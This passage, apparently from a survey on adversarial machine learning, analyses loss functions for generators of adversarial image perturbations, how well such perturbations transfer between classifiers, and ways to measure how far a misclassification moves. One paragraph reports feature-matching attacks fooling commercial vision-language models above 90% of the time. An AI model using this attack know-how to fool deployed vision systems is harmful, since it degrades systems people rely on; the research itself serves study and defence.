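Reversed cross-entropy makes slow progress on images the classifier is confident about. At q_c = 0.99, its gradient with respect to class c's logit is a hundredth of its full strength, and it grows only as q_c falls. NAG's loss has a strong gradient on confident images, but almost none once the label has flipped and q_c is close to zero. The loss −log H has a strong gradient at the start and keeps about a fifth of that strength at q_c = 0.01.

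A generator learns from many images at once, so these strengths also determine how much each image counts. Suppose a batch has two images, one still classified with 99% confidence and one whose old label is already down to 1%. With log q_c (reversed cross-entropy), the push on the fooled image is 99 times as strong as on the other. With −log(1 − q_c) the ratio is reversed, and with −log H the push on the unfooled image is about 4.6 times as strong. Reversed cross-entropy also has no lower bound. Lowering the old label from 1% to 0.01% reduces the loss by 4.6, as much as lowering it from 100% to 1%, but only the drop from 100% to 1% affects the fooling rate.

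Weak gradients have made some attacks less effective in practice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines a defence that projected gradient descent defeated only 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy but over 32% of the time with the margin loss, at the same budget. The paper attributes this to the size of the gradient, which can vary by several orders of magnitude with cross-entropy but seldom by more than one with the margin loss. The attack usually uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which removes the difference in size, but this implementation had left that step out.

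Generator training normally leaves it out as well, but often uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent typical size of the gradient. Adam can make up for a loss that is weak on every image, but it cannot change the balance between images in the same batch because it receives only the sum of their gradients.

### Losses that involve a second class

For the margin loss, the gradient is 1 for the old label, −1 for the runner-up and 0 for everything else. The least-likely loss has the gradient q_ℓ − 1 for the class ranked last and q_j for every other class, including the old label. In the five-class example, moving against the gradient changes the logits in these proportions:

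| Class | log q_c | Margin | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabby cat | −0.134 | −1 | −0.866 |
| tiger cat | +0.117 | +1 | −0.117 |
| lynx | +0.016 | 0 | −0.016 |
| sofa | +0.001 | 0 | −0.001 |
| fire truck | +0.00004 | 0 | +1.000 |

The margin loss applies the whole upward push to the runner-up class, instead of 87.5% of it. The strength of the push stays at 1 however confident the classifier is, then drops to 0 once the runner-up leads the original top class by the margin m. With m = 0, the push stops as soon as the two scores are equal.

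The least-likely loss lowers tiger cat along with tabby cat and raises only fire truck, which has to make up ten logits instead of two. The extra logarithm that Poursaeed and colleagues added also divides the gradient by −log q_ℓ, which is about 10.1 here, so the gradient starts at about a tenth of its usual size. The logarithm helps later, when the chosen class nears 100% and −log q_ℓ approaches zero, because it keeps the gradient from fading as it does with plain cross-entropy.

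This fading may explain a result in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which compares per-image attacks. Attacks based on logits could push the logit output past a limit that attacks based on cross-entropy could not. The cross-entropy attacks were still the fastest and needed the smallest L2 change.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues show that the margin loss and reversed cross-entropy belong to one family of losses, which differ only in the temperature T, a number that divides all logits before the softmax. At T = 0.5, tiger cat's share of the upward push in the example rises to 98.2%, and as T approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, its value under the margin loss. At T = 4 the share falls to 49.3%, and at very high temperatures the scores of all classes except the top one rise about equally.

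### Relativistic cross-entropy

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019) proposed a loss based on how far each logit moves. Let dᵢ be the logit of class i on the perturbed image minus its logit on the clean image. Applying softmax to these differences, instead of to the logits, gives rᵢ. The generator minimises log r_c, where c is the old label. The gradient has the usual softmax form, with 1 − r_c for the old label and −r_j for each other class j.

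At the start of training, the perturbation has hardly any effect, so all differences are near zero and all rᵢ are nearly equal. In the five-class example, fire truck and tiger cat then each get about 25% of the upward push. Later, classes whose scores have already risen get a larger share. Suppose the perturbation has lowered tabby cat by 2 and raised sofa by 1. Sofa now gets 47.5% of the upward push, and the three other classes get 17.5% each. Ordinary reversed cross-entropy would still give tiger cat 86.7% and sofa 1.6%.

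Naseer and colleagues argue that their loss also gives larger gradients, and they observed this in a per-image attack on VGG-16 with 100 images. Their proof is only a sketch, but the claim holds whenever c was the top class on the clean image. Taking differences removes the lead that c had over every other class, so r_c can never exceed q_c, and the strength 1 − r_c can never be less than 1 − q_c. The gain is large when the classifier is confident. With 1,000 classes and q_c = 0.99, the strength at the start is 0.999 instead of 0.01.

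The loss uses the clean logits only as a reference point. Contrary to the paper's claim, it cannot force the classifier to stay confident on clean images, because the classifier's weights are fixed and the clean images do not change.

### From logits to pixels

So far the argument has treated the logits as if the attacker could move them freely. Zhang, Benz and colleagues concede that this is impossible, but expect a good direction for the logits to yield a nearly good one for the pixels. That depends on the classifier. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of all logits with respect to all pixels, and g the loss's gradient in the logits. A small step of size η against the gradient changes the pixels by −ηJᵀg, and this changes the logits by about

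−ηJJᵀg.

The logits change exactly in proportion to g only if JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the pixel gradients of different classes have equal length and are perpendicular. Tabby cats and tiger cats share fur, ears and whiskers, so their pixel gradients probably point in similar directions.

Suppose these two gradients have a cosine of 0.9, the others are at right angles, and all have the same length. A push of −1 on tabby cat and +0.875 on tiger cat then lowers tabby cat by 0.21 and tiger cat by 0.02. Tiger cat falls despite receiving most of the upward push because raising it and lowering tabby cat require opposite changes to largely the same pixels. Lynx rises by 0.12, so its gap to tabby cat closes about 1.8 times as fast as tiger cat's, but that gap is twice as large.

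Training a generator mixes the effects further, because each update is a compromise across many images. With a universal perturbation, the image may have little influence on the outcome. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* describes earlier work on directly optimised patterns, which found that the average logits of perturbed images resemble the logits of the pattern alone. In that case, the pattern largely determines which classes rise, regardless of which class was the runner-up on a particular photograph. NAG's diversity term also adds its own gradient, so even the push on the logits no longer follows the simple rule.

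The logit gradients are therefore a better guide to what a loss favours in per-image attacks than in generators. In the per-image attacks of Zhang, Benz and colleagues, the margin loss did on average produce the closest replacement classes, and the least-likely loss produced the most distant ones.

### Comparing the losses in practice

Poursaeed and colleagues found that −log H and the least-likely loss worked about equally well, and that the margin loss worked best for Inception, but they gave no figures for the comparison. Weng and colleagues later tested six losses systematically. They trained image-dependent generators with each loss on 20,000 images for five passes, with an L∞ budget of 10. They also optimised single patterns directly. The table gives white-box fooling rates in per cent, averaged over VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. COCO is a different collection of photographs, used here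 only for training.

| Loss | Generator, ImageNet | Generator, COCO | Direct optimisation, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cross-entropy | 98.95 | 98.86 | 94.21 |
| Relativistic cross-entropy | 98.49 | 95.85 | 94.20 |
| Margin | 97.91 | 96.72 | 88.25 |
| Cosine similarity | 95.59 | 96.07 | 96.11 |
| Hidden-layer activation | 92.18 | 93.37 | 89.97 |
| Least likely | 87.77 | 85.87 | 87.93 |

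The cosine loss lowers the similarity between the clean and perturbed logits, so it tends to disrupt the original ranking of all the classes. The activation loss does not use the scores and instead makes the hidden layers' activations as large as possible.

Generators trained with the least-likely loss did worst with both sets of training images. Their weakest results were on ResNet-50, where they reached 76.4% with ImageNet images and 70.9% with COCO, compared with 98.0% for reversed cross-entropy with either set. Weng and colleagues conclude that steering towards the farthest boundary works less well than steering towards the nearest, which is consistent with the ten-logit gap in the example.

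The success of reversed cross-entropy is harder to reconcile with the theory, since it is the loss that stalls on confident images. Stalling evidently did not matter much here, possibly because a pattern learned from easy images also weakens the classifier's confidence in difficult ones, whose gradients then grow. Weng and colleagues did not test −log(1 − q_c) or −log H, so it is unknown whether the more even strengths of those losses would help. They reached 99.6% on VGG-16 with log q_c, whereas Poursaeed and colleagues had reached only 80.8% with an image-dependent generator and the same budget. The loss may account for some of that difference, but the two groups' training could have differed in other ways.

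Hashemi and colleagues varied the mix of reversed cross-entropy and their own loss term, which makes the classifier's first layer respond more strongly. Averaged over four classifiers, the fooling rate was 84.7% with cross-entropy alone and 91.3% with the best mix. The first-layer term alone gave 7.0%, so it cannot replace a loss based on the scores. Most of the improvement came from VGG-19, where the rate rose from 71.9% to 93.8%. The other three classifiers gained between 0.3 and 2.3 points, which suggests that one poor training run on VGG-19 may explain much of the average gain.

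Results for relativistic cross-entropy conflict. Naseer and colleagues tested it on classifiers that had played no part in training, and it beat plain cross-entropy on all four, by seven to nine points. Weng and colleagues made the same kind of comparison. These are the fooling rates in per cent on two classifiers that both groups attacked, at a budget of 10:

| Experiment | Source classifier and training images | VGG-16, plain | VGG-16, relativistic | DenseNet-121, plain | DenseNet-121, relativistic |
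|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues | ResNet-152, paintings | 79.2 | 87.0 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| Weng and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 86.0 | 89.5 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
| Weng and colleagues | ResNet-50, COCO | 83.8 | 84.5 | 83.7 | 69.9 |

The relativistic loss helps on VGG-16 in every row, but on DenseNet-121 it gains 9 points in one experiment and loses 10 and 14 in the others. Plain cross-entropy did better on average across the four classifiers that Weng and colleagues attacked, with both source classifiers and both sets of training images. Naseer and colleagues attribute their gain to a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the kind of image used in training. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports this explanation as something researchers believe. The relativistic loss did worst with COCO, and those results do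 not support the explanation.

The targeted version of the relativistic loss shows how much chance may affect the results. It adds the cross-entropy of the clean image to the ordinary targeted loss. That term does not depend on the generator, so its gradient is zero and the two losses should train identical generators. Yet when Weng and colleagues trained against ResNet-50 on ImageNet images, the ordinary loss produced the chosen label for 54.7% of images and the relativistic one for 58.9%, each averaged over eight labels. If their code follows the formula, this difference of about four points is random variation between training runs. Gaps of that size between untargeted losses are then weak evidence that one is better, but the least-likely loss's deficit of about 11 points on ImageNet is harder to attribute to chance.

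## Do learned perturbations work on other classifiers?

A company that sorts uploaded photographs can run its classifier on its own servers and keep the weights private, so an attacker has to rely on perturbations that transfer from another classifier. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies a strict version of this setting, in which the attacker sends no queries to the target classifier while making the perturbations. NAG's generators fooled other classifiers less often than the one they were trained on, and later work has tried to close that gap.

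### Overfitting to the source classifier

A perturbation can fit its source classifier too closely to work well on others. Wang and colleagues found that perturbations built on ResNet-50 in ten small gradient steps fool that network far more often than those built in one large step. On three other convolutional networks, however, the ten-step perturbations had an average success rate of 29.3%, compared with 45.2% for the one-step perturbations. The additional steps evidently fitted the perturbations to details of ResNet-50 that the other networks do not share.

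Generators can overfit in the same way. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) retrained Poursaeed and colleagues' generator on 1.2 million ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 10. When trained against VGG-16, it fooled that classifier on 99.9% of images and four other classifiers on an average of 55.5%.

They blame the loss, which is based on output scores and so depends on exactly where one classifier draws the boundaries between its classes. Another classifier may draw them elsewhere. To find something that classifiers have in common, they generated images that strongly activate individual filters in several networks. Filters near the input respond to colours and edges, those in the middle to textures, and those near the output to whole objects. The middle filters look similar from one network to the next, while those near the output differ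 more. This comparison was made by eye, but it suggested a different aim for training.

### Training on features instead of scores

Most of the training loop stays the same. The program runs a clean image x through the frozen classifier and records the activations at a middle layer ℓ, written f_ℓ(x). In VGG-16 the chosen layer has 512 channels. Each channel is a 28 × 28 grid showing how strongly one filter responds at each position, so f_ℓ(x) consists of 401,408 numbers. The generator then produces an altered image, and the program clips it to within ε of x to get x̂. The classifier processes x̂ up to the same layer, which gives f_ℓ(x̂). The loss is

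L = −‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x̂)‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of activations, with a minus sign so that lowering the loss drives them apart.

This loss doesn't use labels or class scores. If a is an activation on the clean image and â is the same activation on the perturbed image, the gradient with respect to â is −2(â − a). Training therefore pushes each activation further in the direction it has already moved, and pushes hardest on the activations that have moved furthest.

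The top score usually falls anyway, because the later layers compute the scores from these activations. In a made-up classifier with two middle channels, one for fur and one for rings, the tabby cat logit is 2 × fur − 0.5 × rings and the manhole cover logit is 0.8 × rings. If a cat photograph produces a fur activation of 4 and a rings activation of 0, the logits are 8 for tabby cat and 0 for manhole cover. If the perturbation raises rings to 10 and leaves fur at 4, tabby cat drops to 3 and manhole cover rises to 8. But the loss doesn't guarantee that the label will change. If rings lowered both logits equally, the activations would move just as far and the label would stay the same.

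The feature loss works as well as a score-based loss on the source classifier and better on other classifiers. The table gives fooling rates in per cent at a budget of 10, on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. "Relativistic" is the loss by Naseer and colleagues.

| Source classifier | On the source: cross-entropy | On the source: features | On four others: cross-entropy | On four others: relativistic | On four others: features |
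|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 97.6 | 99.7 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 90.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 96.5 | 99.5 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 94.9 |
| SqueezeNet | 99.8 | 99.7 | 62.6 | 66.3 | 83.0 |

The feature loss beats cross-entropy by 6 to 20 points on classifiers the generator was not trained against. The choice of training classifier matters at least as much, since cross-entropy with Inception-v3 transfers better than the feature loss with VGG-16. Transfer is also stronger in one direction than the other. With the feature loss, a generator trained against Inception-v3 fools VGG-16 on 98.7% of images, while one trained against VGG-16 fools Inception-v3 on 46.6%.

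The comparison favors the feature loss because Nakka and Salzmann tried about five layers per source classifier and kept the best. They report that the best layer was the same whichever classifier they attacked, but an attacker still needs at least one classifier besides the source to find it. The choice of layer matters because layers near the input need a larger perturbation, while perturbations based on layers near the output transfer poorly. The poor result that Hashemi and colleagues got from their first-layer term alone is consistent with this.

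### Training on the wrong pictures

An attacker may not have the kind of images that the attacked classifier learned from. Nakka and Salzmann therefore also trained generators on comics, paintings and chest X-rays, still using ImageNet classifiers as sources and ImageNet photographs for the test. These are the average fooling rates in per cent over all 20 pairs of different source and attacked classifiers:

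| Training images | Cross-entropy | Relativistic | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.5 | 76.5 | 86.8 |
| Comics | 71.3 | 75.8 | 88.6 |
| Paintings | 66.5 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 37.8 | 37.2 | 56.7 |

The paper's averages for the last three rows are higher because they include attacks on the source classifier itself. Even without those attacks, training the generator on comics works about as well as training it on ImageNet photographs. The generator apparently doesn't need to learn what robins or fire trucks look like, as long as its training pictures activate roughly the same channels as ImageNet photographs do, whereas chest X-rays activate rather different ones.

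In a harder test, the source classifier was also unrelated to ImageNet and was trained to recognise diseases on chest X-rays. Generators trained against it with the feature loss still fooled ImageNet classifiers on an average of 68.5% of photographs, compared with 59.0% for cross-entropy and 50.0% for the relativistic loss. The perturbations also worked on object detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. At a budget of 16, generators trained on comics with the feature loss cut the detectors' mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 62.7 to 10.0. Generators trained with the other two losses cut it to 22.2 and 21.1.

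Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, point out that most studies of transfer use source and attacked classifiers with the same training data and list of classes, which a real attacker may not know. They argue that these tests overstate how well perturbations transfer, because networks trained on the same data learn similar internal representations.

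To remove this advantage, they collected about two million images from the web and trained their own source classifiers on small subsets. The simplest classifiers only distinguished pictures of one thing, such as a koala or a police van, from all others. Generators trained against these two-class networks, using a design based on that of Poursaeed and colleagues, lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers by 10.7 to 20.5 points, depending on the generator version.

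That is far less than the fooling rates above, but missing knowledge of the data is only one possible reason. Training a network to tell koalas from everything else, on about a thousand pictures per class, does little to make it develop a rich set of texture filters. The perturbations in the chest X-ray experiment transferred well even though its data and labels were also unrelated, but it used a more capable source network and a feature loss. So the objection holds for many published figures, but it does not show that transfer depends on shared data.

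### One pattern and a few channels

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found that a feature-level generator produces nearly the same pattern for every image, even though it receives the image as input. With VGG-16 as the source model, the pattern consisted of small circles. It strongly disrupted one of 512 channels, moderately disrupted a handful of others, and hardly changed about 424 (83%). The eight most disrupted channels all respond to circular textures.

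The squared distance partly explains this. Moving one activation by 10 adds 100 to the distance, while moving ten activations by 1 each adds 10, so training favours a few large changes over many small ones. But the same thing happened with a related generator whose loss uses the angle between the two sets of activations, so squaring cannot be the whole reason.

A generator that relies on one texture will fail on classifiers that are not very sensitive to that texture. Nakka and Alahi therefore trained a separate generator for each of the 512 channels, using the same squared distance restricted to that channel. To save time, they trained all 512 on about 3% of ImageNet's training images, ranked them by how often they fooled DenseNet-121, and fully trained only the best 40. They then attacked 41 ImageNet classifiers, compared with a handful in earlier studies. The table gives average fooling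 rates in per cent at a budget of 10, with VGG-16 as the source throughout. Hybrid or efficient designs mostly combine convolution with ideas from transformers.

| Loss | 16 convolutional networks | 18 hybrid or efficient designs | 7 vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.2 | 27.2 | 16.0 |
| Relativistic | 60.9 | 34.2 | 17.9 |
| Features, squared distance | 71.5 | 35.4 | 15.5 |
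| Features, angle | 64.8 | 32.7 | 18.9 |
| Single channel, one attempt | 84.0 | 53.6 | 25.0 |
| Single channel, up to ten attempts | 93.9 | 74.1 | 44.9 |

The squared feature loss clearly improves on cross-entropy on convolutional networks but does slightly worse on vision transformers, which suggests that the textures convolutional networks share matter less to other types of classifier. The single-channel generator leads in all three groups, though it loses narrowly to another method on three classifiers, two of them plain vision transformers.

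Part of that lead probably comes from how the generator was selected. The single-channel generator was the best of 512 candidates on DenseNet-121, which is also one of the 41 attacked classifiers, while each rival method had only one generator. Nakka and Alahi repeated the selection using only VGG-16 and lost at most two points in any group, but they measured this with 40 attempts per image. With that many attempts, it matters little which generator is tried first.

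The row with ten attempts describes a different kind of attack, which succeeds on an image if any of ten generators fools the classifier. The attacker therefore has to send each version to the attacked classifier and check its answer. The rival methods had one attempt. The additional generators also help less on transformers than independent attempts would. Ten independent attempts with a success rate of only 10% each would fool the classifier on 65% of images, but the measured rate is 44.9%, so the generators tend to fail on the same images.

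The same generators were also tested on classifiers for bird species, aircraft models and cars, whose classes overlap little with ImageNet's. Their average accuracy on clean images was 90.8%. A single perturbation lowered it to about 70% with either score-based loss, 50.1% with the squared feature loss and 40.9% with the single-channel loss. The gap between score-based and feature-based training is especially wide on these classifiers, as one would expect if training on output scores makes a generator specific to the source classifier's classes.

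### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests seven generation-based attacks on the same 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. It also covers per-image attacks at that budget. The table averages their success rates, in per cent, over three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four classifiers that Wang and colleagues count as vision transformers.

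| Attack | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation-based** | | |
| Feature-level generator (Nakka and Salzmann's) | 99.0 | 78.9 |
| Relativistic generator (Naseer and colleagues') | 97.8 | 60.8 |
| DSVA, trained on features of transformers | 90.0 | 53.0 |
| GE-AdvGAN | 86.7 | 23.8 |
| ADA | 82.0 | 32.2 |
| FAP | 59.4 | 26.9 |
| DiffAttack, based on a diffusion model | 49.9 | 41.7 |
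| **Per-image** | | |
| Ten gradient steps | 29.3 | 12.3 |
| Ten gradient steps with momentum | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 |

Every attack does worse on the transformers. On average, the feature-level generator loses 20 points and GE-AdvGAN loses 63. Results also vary widely among the four transformers: the feature-level generator reaches 98.4% on Visformer but 53.5% on the plain ViT. Nakka and Alahi classify Visformer as a hybrid because it contains convolutional layers, so it probably shares more features with a convolutional source. DSVA, which learned from transformer features, has the highest rate of any generator on the plain ViT (56.3%) but does much worse than the feature-level generator on the other three.

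Part of the difficulty comes from using a convolutional source. TGR, a per-image attack in the benchmark, uses the plain ViT as its source instead. It worked about equally well on both types of network, fooling the four convolutional networks on an average of 68.9% of images and the three other transformers on 68.5%.

At this budget, the best trained generator far outperforms simple per-image attacks, but the strongest per-image methods match or beat it on transformers. MEF searches for perturbations that keep working when the image changes slightly, and OPS applies many random transformations while computing its gradients. Both need much more computation per image than a single pass through a generator. However, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) points out that generators often need additional training data, whereas a per-image attack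 can start from one picture.

Wang and colleagues advise against comparing families of attack directly, partly because an attacker can combine them. This table also calls for caution because some of the generators may not have been trained against ResNet-50, the benchmark's default source. Five of the seven generation-based attacks did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, although an attack usually works best on its own source.

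The benchmark's other warnings concern the way researchers test transfer:

- Several newer attacks do worse than older ones, because their inventors compared them with weak or unsuitable rivals.
- A widely used software library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so two studies of "ResNet-50" may have attacked different classifiers.
- Some studies feed perturbed images to the classifier as exact decimal numbers. A real attacker usually has to save the picture as a file, which rounds the pixel values and may weaken the perturbation.

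The feature-level generator's results can depend heavily on the test set-up. It fooled Swin, a vision transformer, on 17.9% of images in Nakka and Alahi's experiments and on 94.1% in the benchmark. Nakka and Alahi allowed a change of 10 grey levels, while the benchmark allowed 16, and the source classifiers and software versions may also have differed. Neither figure alone is a reliable estimate of how vulnerable Swin is to learned perturbations.

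Targeted perturbations transfer less well. M3D, the best generator for this task in the benchmark, produced the chosen label for an average of 76.0% of images on the three convolutional networks and 51.3% on the four transformers. It almost never succeeded on classifiers trained to resist perturbations.

### Less visible perturbations and newer systems

Of the seven generation-based methods, DiffAttack has the lowest success rate on convolutional networks. It makes its changes inside a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic pictures, so the result tends to look natural. Wang and colleagues conclude that it trades some success on other classifiers for changes that are harder to see.

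Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, measured both sides of this trade-off between transfer and invisibility. They showed eight people one picture at a time and asked whether it was original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of clean images to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and 11.5% of those from P2FA, a strong per-image attack. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the average success rate was 51.1% for DiffAttack and 83.4% for P2FA. Eight people are too few for precise figures, but the difference in visibility is large.

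Shaar and colleagues' own attack also uses part of an image-generating model. It encodes each image as a shorter list of numbers, adjusts that list separately for each image and decodes the result. Its changes are broad and smooth, with little fine-grained noise. Built on ResNet-50, the attack fooled four transformers on an average of 86.5% of images, compared with 72.8% for the best competing attack. Shaar and colleagues credit the smoothness, arguing that broad changes affect features that convolutional networks and transformers share.

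Their ablation experiments complicate that explanation. Removing the step that smooths the perturbation raised the average success rate from 89.9% to 98.2% but made the images less like the originals. The attack also penalises changes beyond 16/255 without forbidding them, so it may have exceeded the limit imposed on the attacks it was compared with. People recognised its images as modified about as often as they did images from ordinary attacks, and mistook only 19.0% of its images for originals.

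Perturbations can also transfer to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, whose weights are not public. The attack alters each picture separately so that its features resemble those of another chosen picture. Like the feature-level generators, it works on internal features that different models appear to share, but it can keep adjusting each picture, whereas a trained generator makes its perturbation in one pass. The result therefore shows that transfer to such systems was possible in early 2025, but not that a generator could have achieved it.

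## How far does the predicted class move?

The fooling rate counts one success whether a perturbation makes a classifier mistake a terrier for another breed of terrier or for a fire truck. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, object that this hides how serious the error is. Mixing up two breeds may do no harm, while misreading a stop sign can cause an accident. The objection matters on ImageNet because about 12% of its classes are dogs. An attack that only swapped one breed for another could reach a fooling rate of 100% on dog photographs.

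Researchers measure the distance between the old and new labels in two ways. Rank distance uses the classifier's ordering of the classes, and semantic distance uses a human-compiled hierarchy of word meanings. Two classes can be close by one measure and far apart by the other.

### Distance in rank

In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) proposed two rank measures. Both require sorting the classes by probability, once for the clean image and once for the perturbed image.

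- Old Label's New Rank is the position of the old label on the perturbed image.
- New Label's Old Rank is the position that the new label had on the clean image.

Whenever the label changes, both numbers are at least 2. The five-class example with the tabby cat shows that they can differ widely. Suppose two perturbations of the same photograph change the logits as follows, with ranks in brackets:

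| Class | Clean image | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabby cat | 8 (1) | −3 (5) | 7 (2) |
| tiger cat | 6 (2) | 7 (1) | 5 (3) |
| lynx | 4 (3) | 5 (2) | 4 (4) |
| sofa | 1 (4) | 1 (3) | 1 (5) |
| fire truck | −2 (5) | −2 (4) | 9 (1) |

In outcome A, the new label is tiger cat, which was previously in second place, so New Label's Old Rank is 2. Tiger cat is nearly right, but the correct label, tabby cat, has dropped to last place with a probability of 0.004%, so Old Label's New Rank is 5. In outcome B, fire truck rises from fifth place to first, so New Label's Old Rank is 5. Fire truck is badly wrong, but tabby cat falls only to second place, with a probability of 11.7%, so Old Label's New Rank is 2.

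With 1,000 classes, a replacement picked at random from the other 999 would have an average old rank of 501. Ganeshan and colleagues report only averages over the misclassified images, and a few extreme cases can dominate such an average. If nine images in ten switch to the runner-up and the tenth switches to the class in 550th place, New Label's Old Rank averages about 57, even though the typical new label was ranked second.

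### Distance in meaning

Semantic measures mostly rely on WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns from the general to the specific. ImageNet took its classes from it. The real hierarchy has many levels, but a simplified version is enough for the five-class example:

```
thing
├── animal ── cat family ──┬── domestic cat ──┬── tabby cat
│                          │                  └── tiger cat
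│                          └── wildcat ────────── lynx
└── artefact ──┬── furniture ── seat ── sofa
               └── vehicle ── truck ── fire truck
```

Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two classes. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) uses 1 divided by the path length as a similarity score.

The other two measures use the lowest common ancestor, which is the most specific category that contains both classes. For tabby cat and lynx, it is the cat family. Wu–Palmer similarity compares the depth of this ancestor with the depths of the two classes:

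Wup(x, y) = 2 · depth(a) / (depth(x) + depth(y)),

where a is the lowest common ancestor of x and y, and "thing" at the top has depth 1. The result is 1 for identical classes and approaches 0 for unrelated ones.

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, define the lowest-common-ancestor distance as

D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(a),

where y is the correct class, y′ is the predicted class and f is a property of a node, such as its depth. To measure an attack, one can put the old label in place of the correct class. With depth as f, the example gives these values:

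| Replacement for tabby cat | Lowest common ancestor | Path length | Wu–Palmer similarity | Ancestor distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger cat | domestic cat | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| lynx | cat family | 4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| sofa | thing | 8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| fire truck | thing | 8 | 0.2 | 4 |

The measures agree here because all five classes are at the same depth. Some WordNet branches have more levels than others, so a path length of 4 can mean a small difference in one branch and a large one in another. For this reason, f can be something other than depth. Shi and colleagues use information content, which is higher for categories that cover fewer classes.

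Sofa and fire truck have the same values in all three columns, although cats often lie on sofas and a classifier may well have learned that association. WordNet records what things are, but not what they look like or where people photograph them.

Averages of semantic distance can also mislead. *Hier-COS* (2025), a paper on classifiers that use the class hierarchy, criticises the common practice of averaging distance over only the misclassified images, because it favours methods that make many mild mistakes. Suppose one attack turns 100 cats into fire trucks, while another does the same and also turns 300 tabby cats into tiger cats. The second attack changes four times as many labels, but its average distance is much lower. The shape of the hierarchy also affects the average, because a class with no close relatives has a high distance however mild the mistake.

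### Which attacks leave the old label near the top?

Ganeshan and colleagues applied their rank measures to projected gradient descent, a per-image attack. They ran it with three of the losses that generators also use: reversed cross-entropy on the predicted label, the logit margin and the least-likely loss. The images came from a set of 5,000 that researchers had assembled for a 2017 competition. Each attack had access to the classifier and took five steps within an L∞ budget of 4. These are the average ranks over the misclassified images:

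| Attacked classifier | New label's old rank: reversed cross-entropy | Margin | Least likely | Old label's new rank: reversed cross-entropy | Margin | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57 | 6 | 540 | 308 | 29 | 218 |
| ResNet-152 | 21 | 5 | 594 | 247 | 22 | 90 |
| Inception-v3 | 62 | 22 | 599 | 525 | 64 | 92 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 75 | 45 | 314 | 314 | 44 | 67 |
| PNASNet-Large | 124 | 59 | 319 | 336 | 71 | 119 |

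Reversed cross-entropy and the margin loss both have an average fooling rate of 97.1%, but the originally predicted class drops to an average rank of 346 under reversed cross-entropy and only 46 under the margin loss. This fits their logit gradients, since only the margin loss's gradient becomes zero once another class leads by enough.

The least-likely loss resembles outcome B. Its new labels come from far down the original ranking, but the old label stays higher than under reversed cross-entropy on all five classifiers. Its average fooling rate is also lower, at 85.3%. If every successful attack had produced the class originally ranked last, New Label's Old Rank would be 1,000. The actual averages lie between 314 and 599, so the attack often changed the label to some other class. Five small steps were probably too few to move the last-ranked class to the top.

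Ganeshan and colleagues conclude that existing attacks either produce a distant new label or remove the old one, but not both. They attribute this to losses that depend only on the output scores, which they think leave much of the original image intact in the classifier's internal features. To check this, they reconstructed images from VGG-16's features. The reconstruction from an image perturbed with the least-likely loss looked remarkably like the one from the clean image.

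A test on image captions gives firmer support. Ganeshan and colleagues made perturbations on the ordinary Inception-v3, with a budget of 8, and tested them on Show-and-Tell, a captioning program built on a version of Inception-v3 with further training. The program's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 103 to about 48 with reversed cross-entropy and 47 with the least-likely loss. White noise scored 3, so the program could still describe part of the scene, though much of the information was lost. Some of it may have survived because the extra training made the program's network slightly different from the one used to build the attack.

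Training a classifier to resist perturbations can shorten the moves considerably, but it does not always keep the new label close. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked a classifier trained with adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that encourages similar logits for clean and perturbed images. With a budget of 8, the new label's average old rank was 21 under the least-likely loss and 11 under the margin loss. But an Inception-v3 with a simpler kind of adversarial training still had an average of 347 under the least-likely loss at the same budget.

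### Semantic distance in per-image attacks

In a 2020 study, Mopuri and colleagues compared seven attacks, five per-image and two universal. They attacked CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, using 10,000 images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Most attacks had an L∞ budget of 10. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack had no limit because they search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

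One of their measures extends the fooling rate by counting an attack as successful "at rank K" only if it pushes the old label out of the top K classes, so K = 1 gives the ordinary fooling rate. They computed the success rate for values of K up to 100 and summarised each curve by the area under it. An area near 1 means the attack nearly always pushes the old label out of the top 100.

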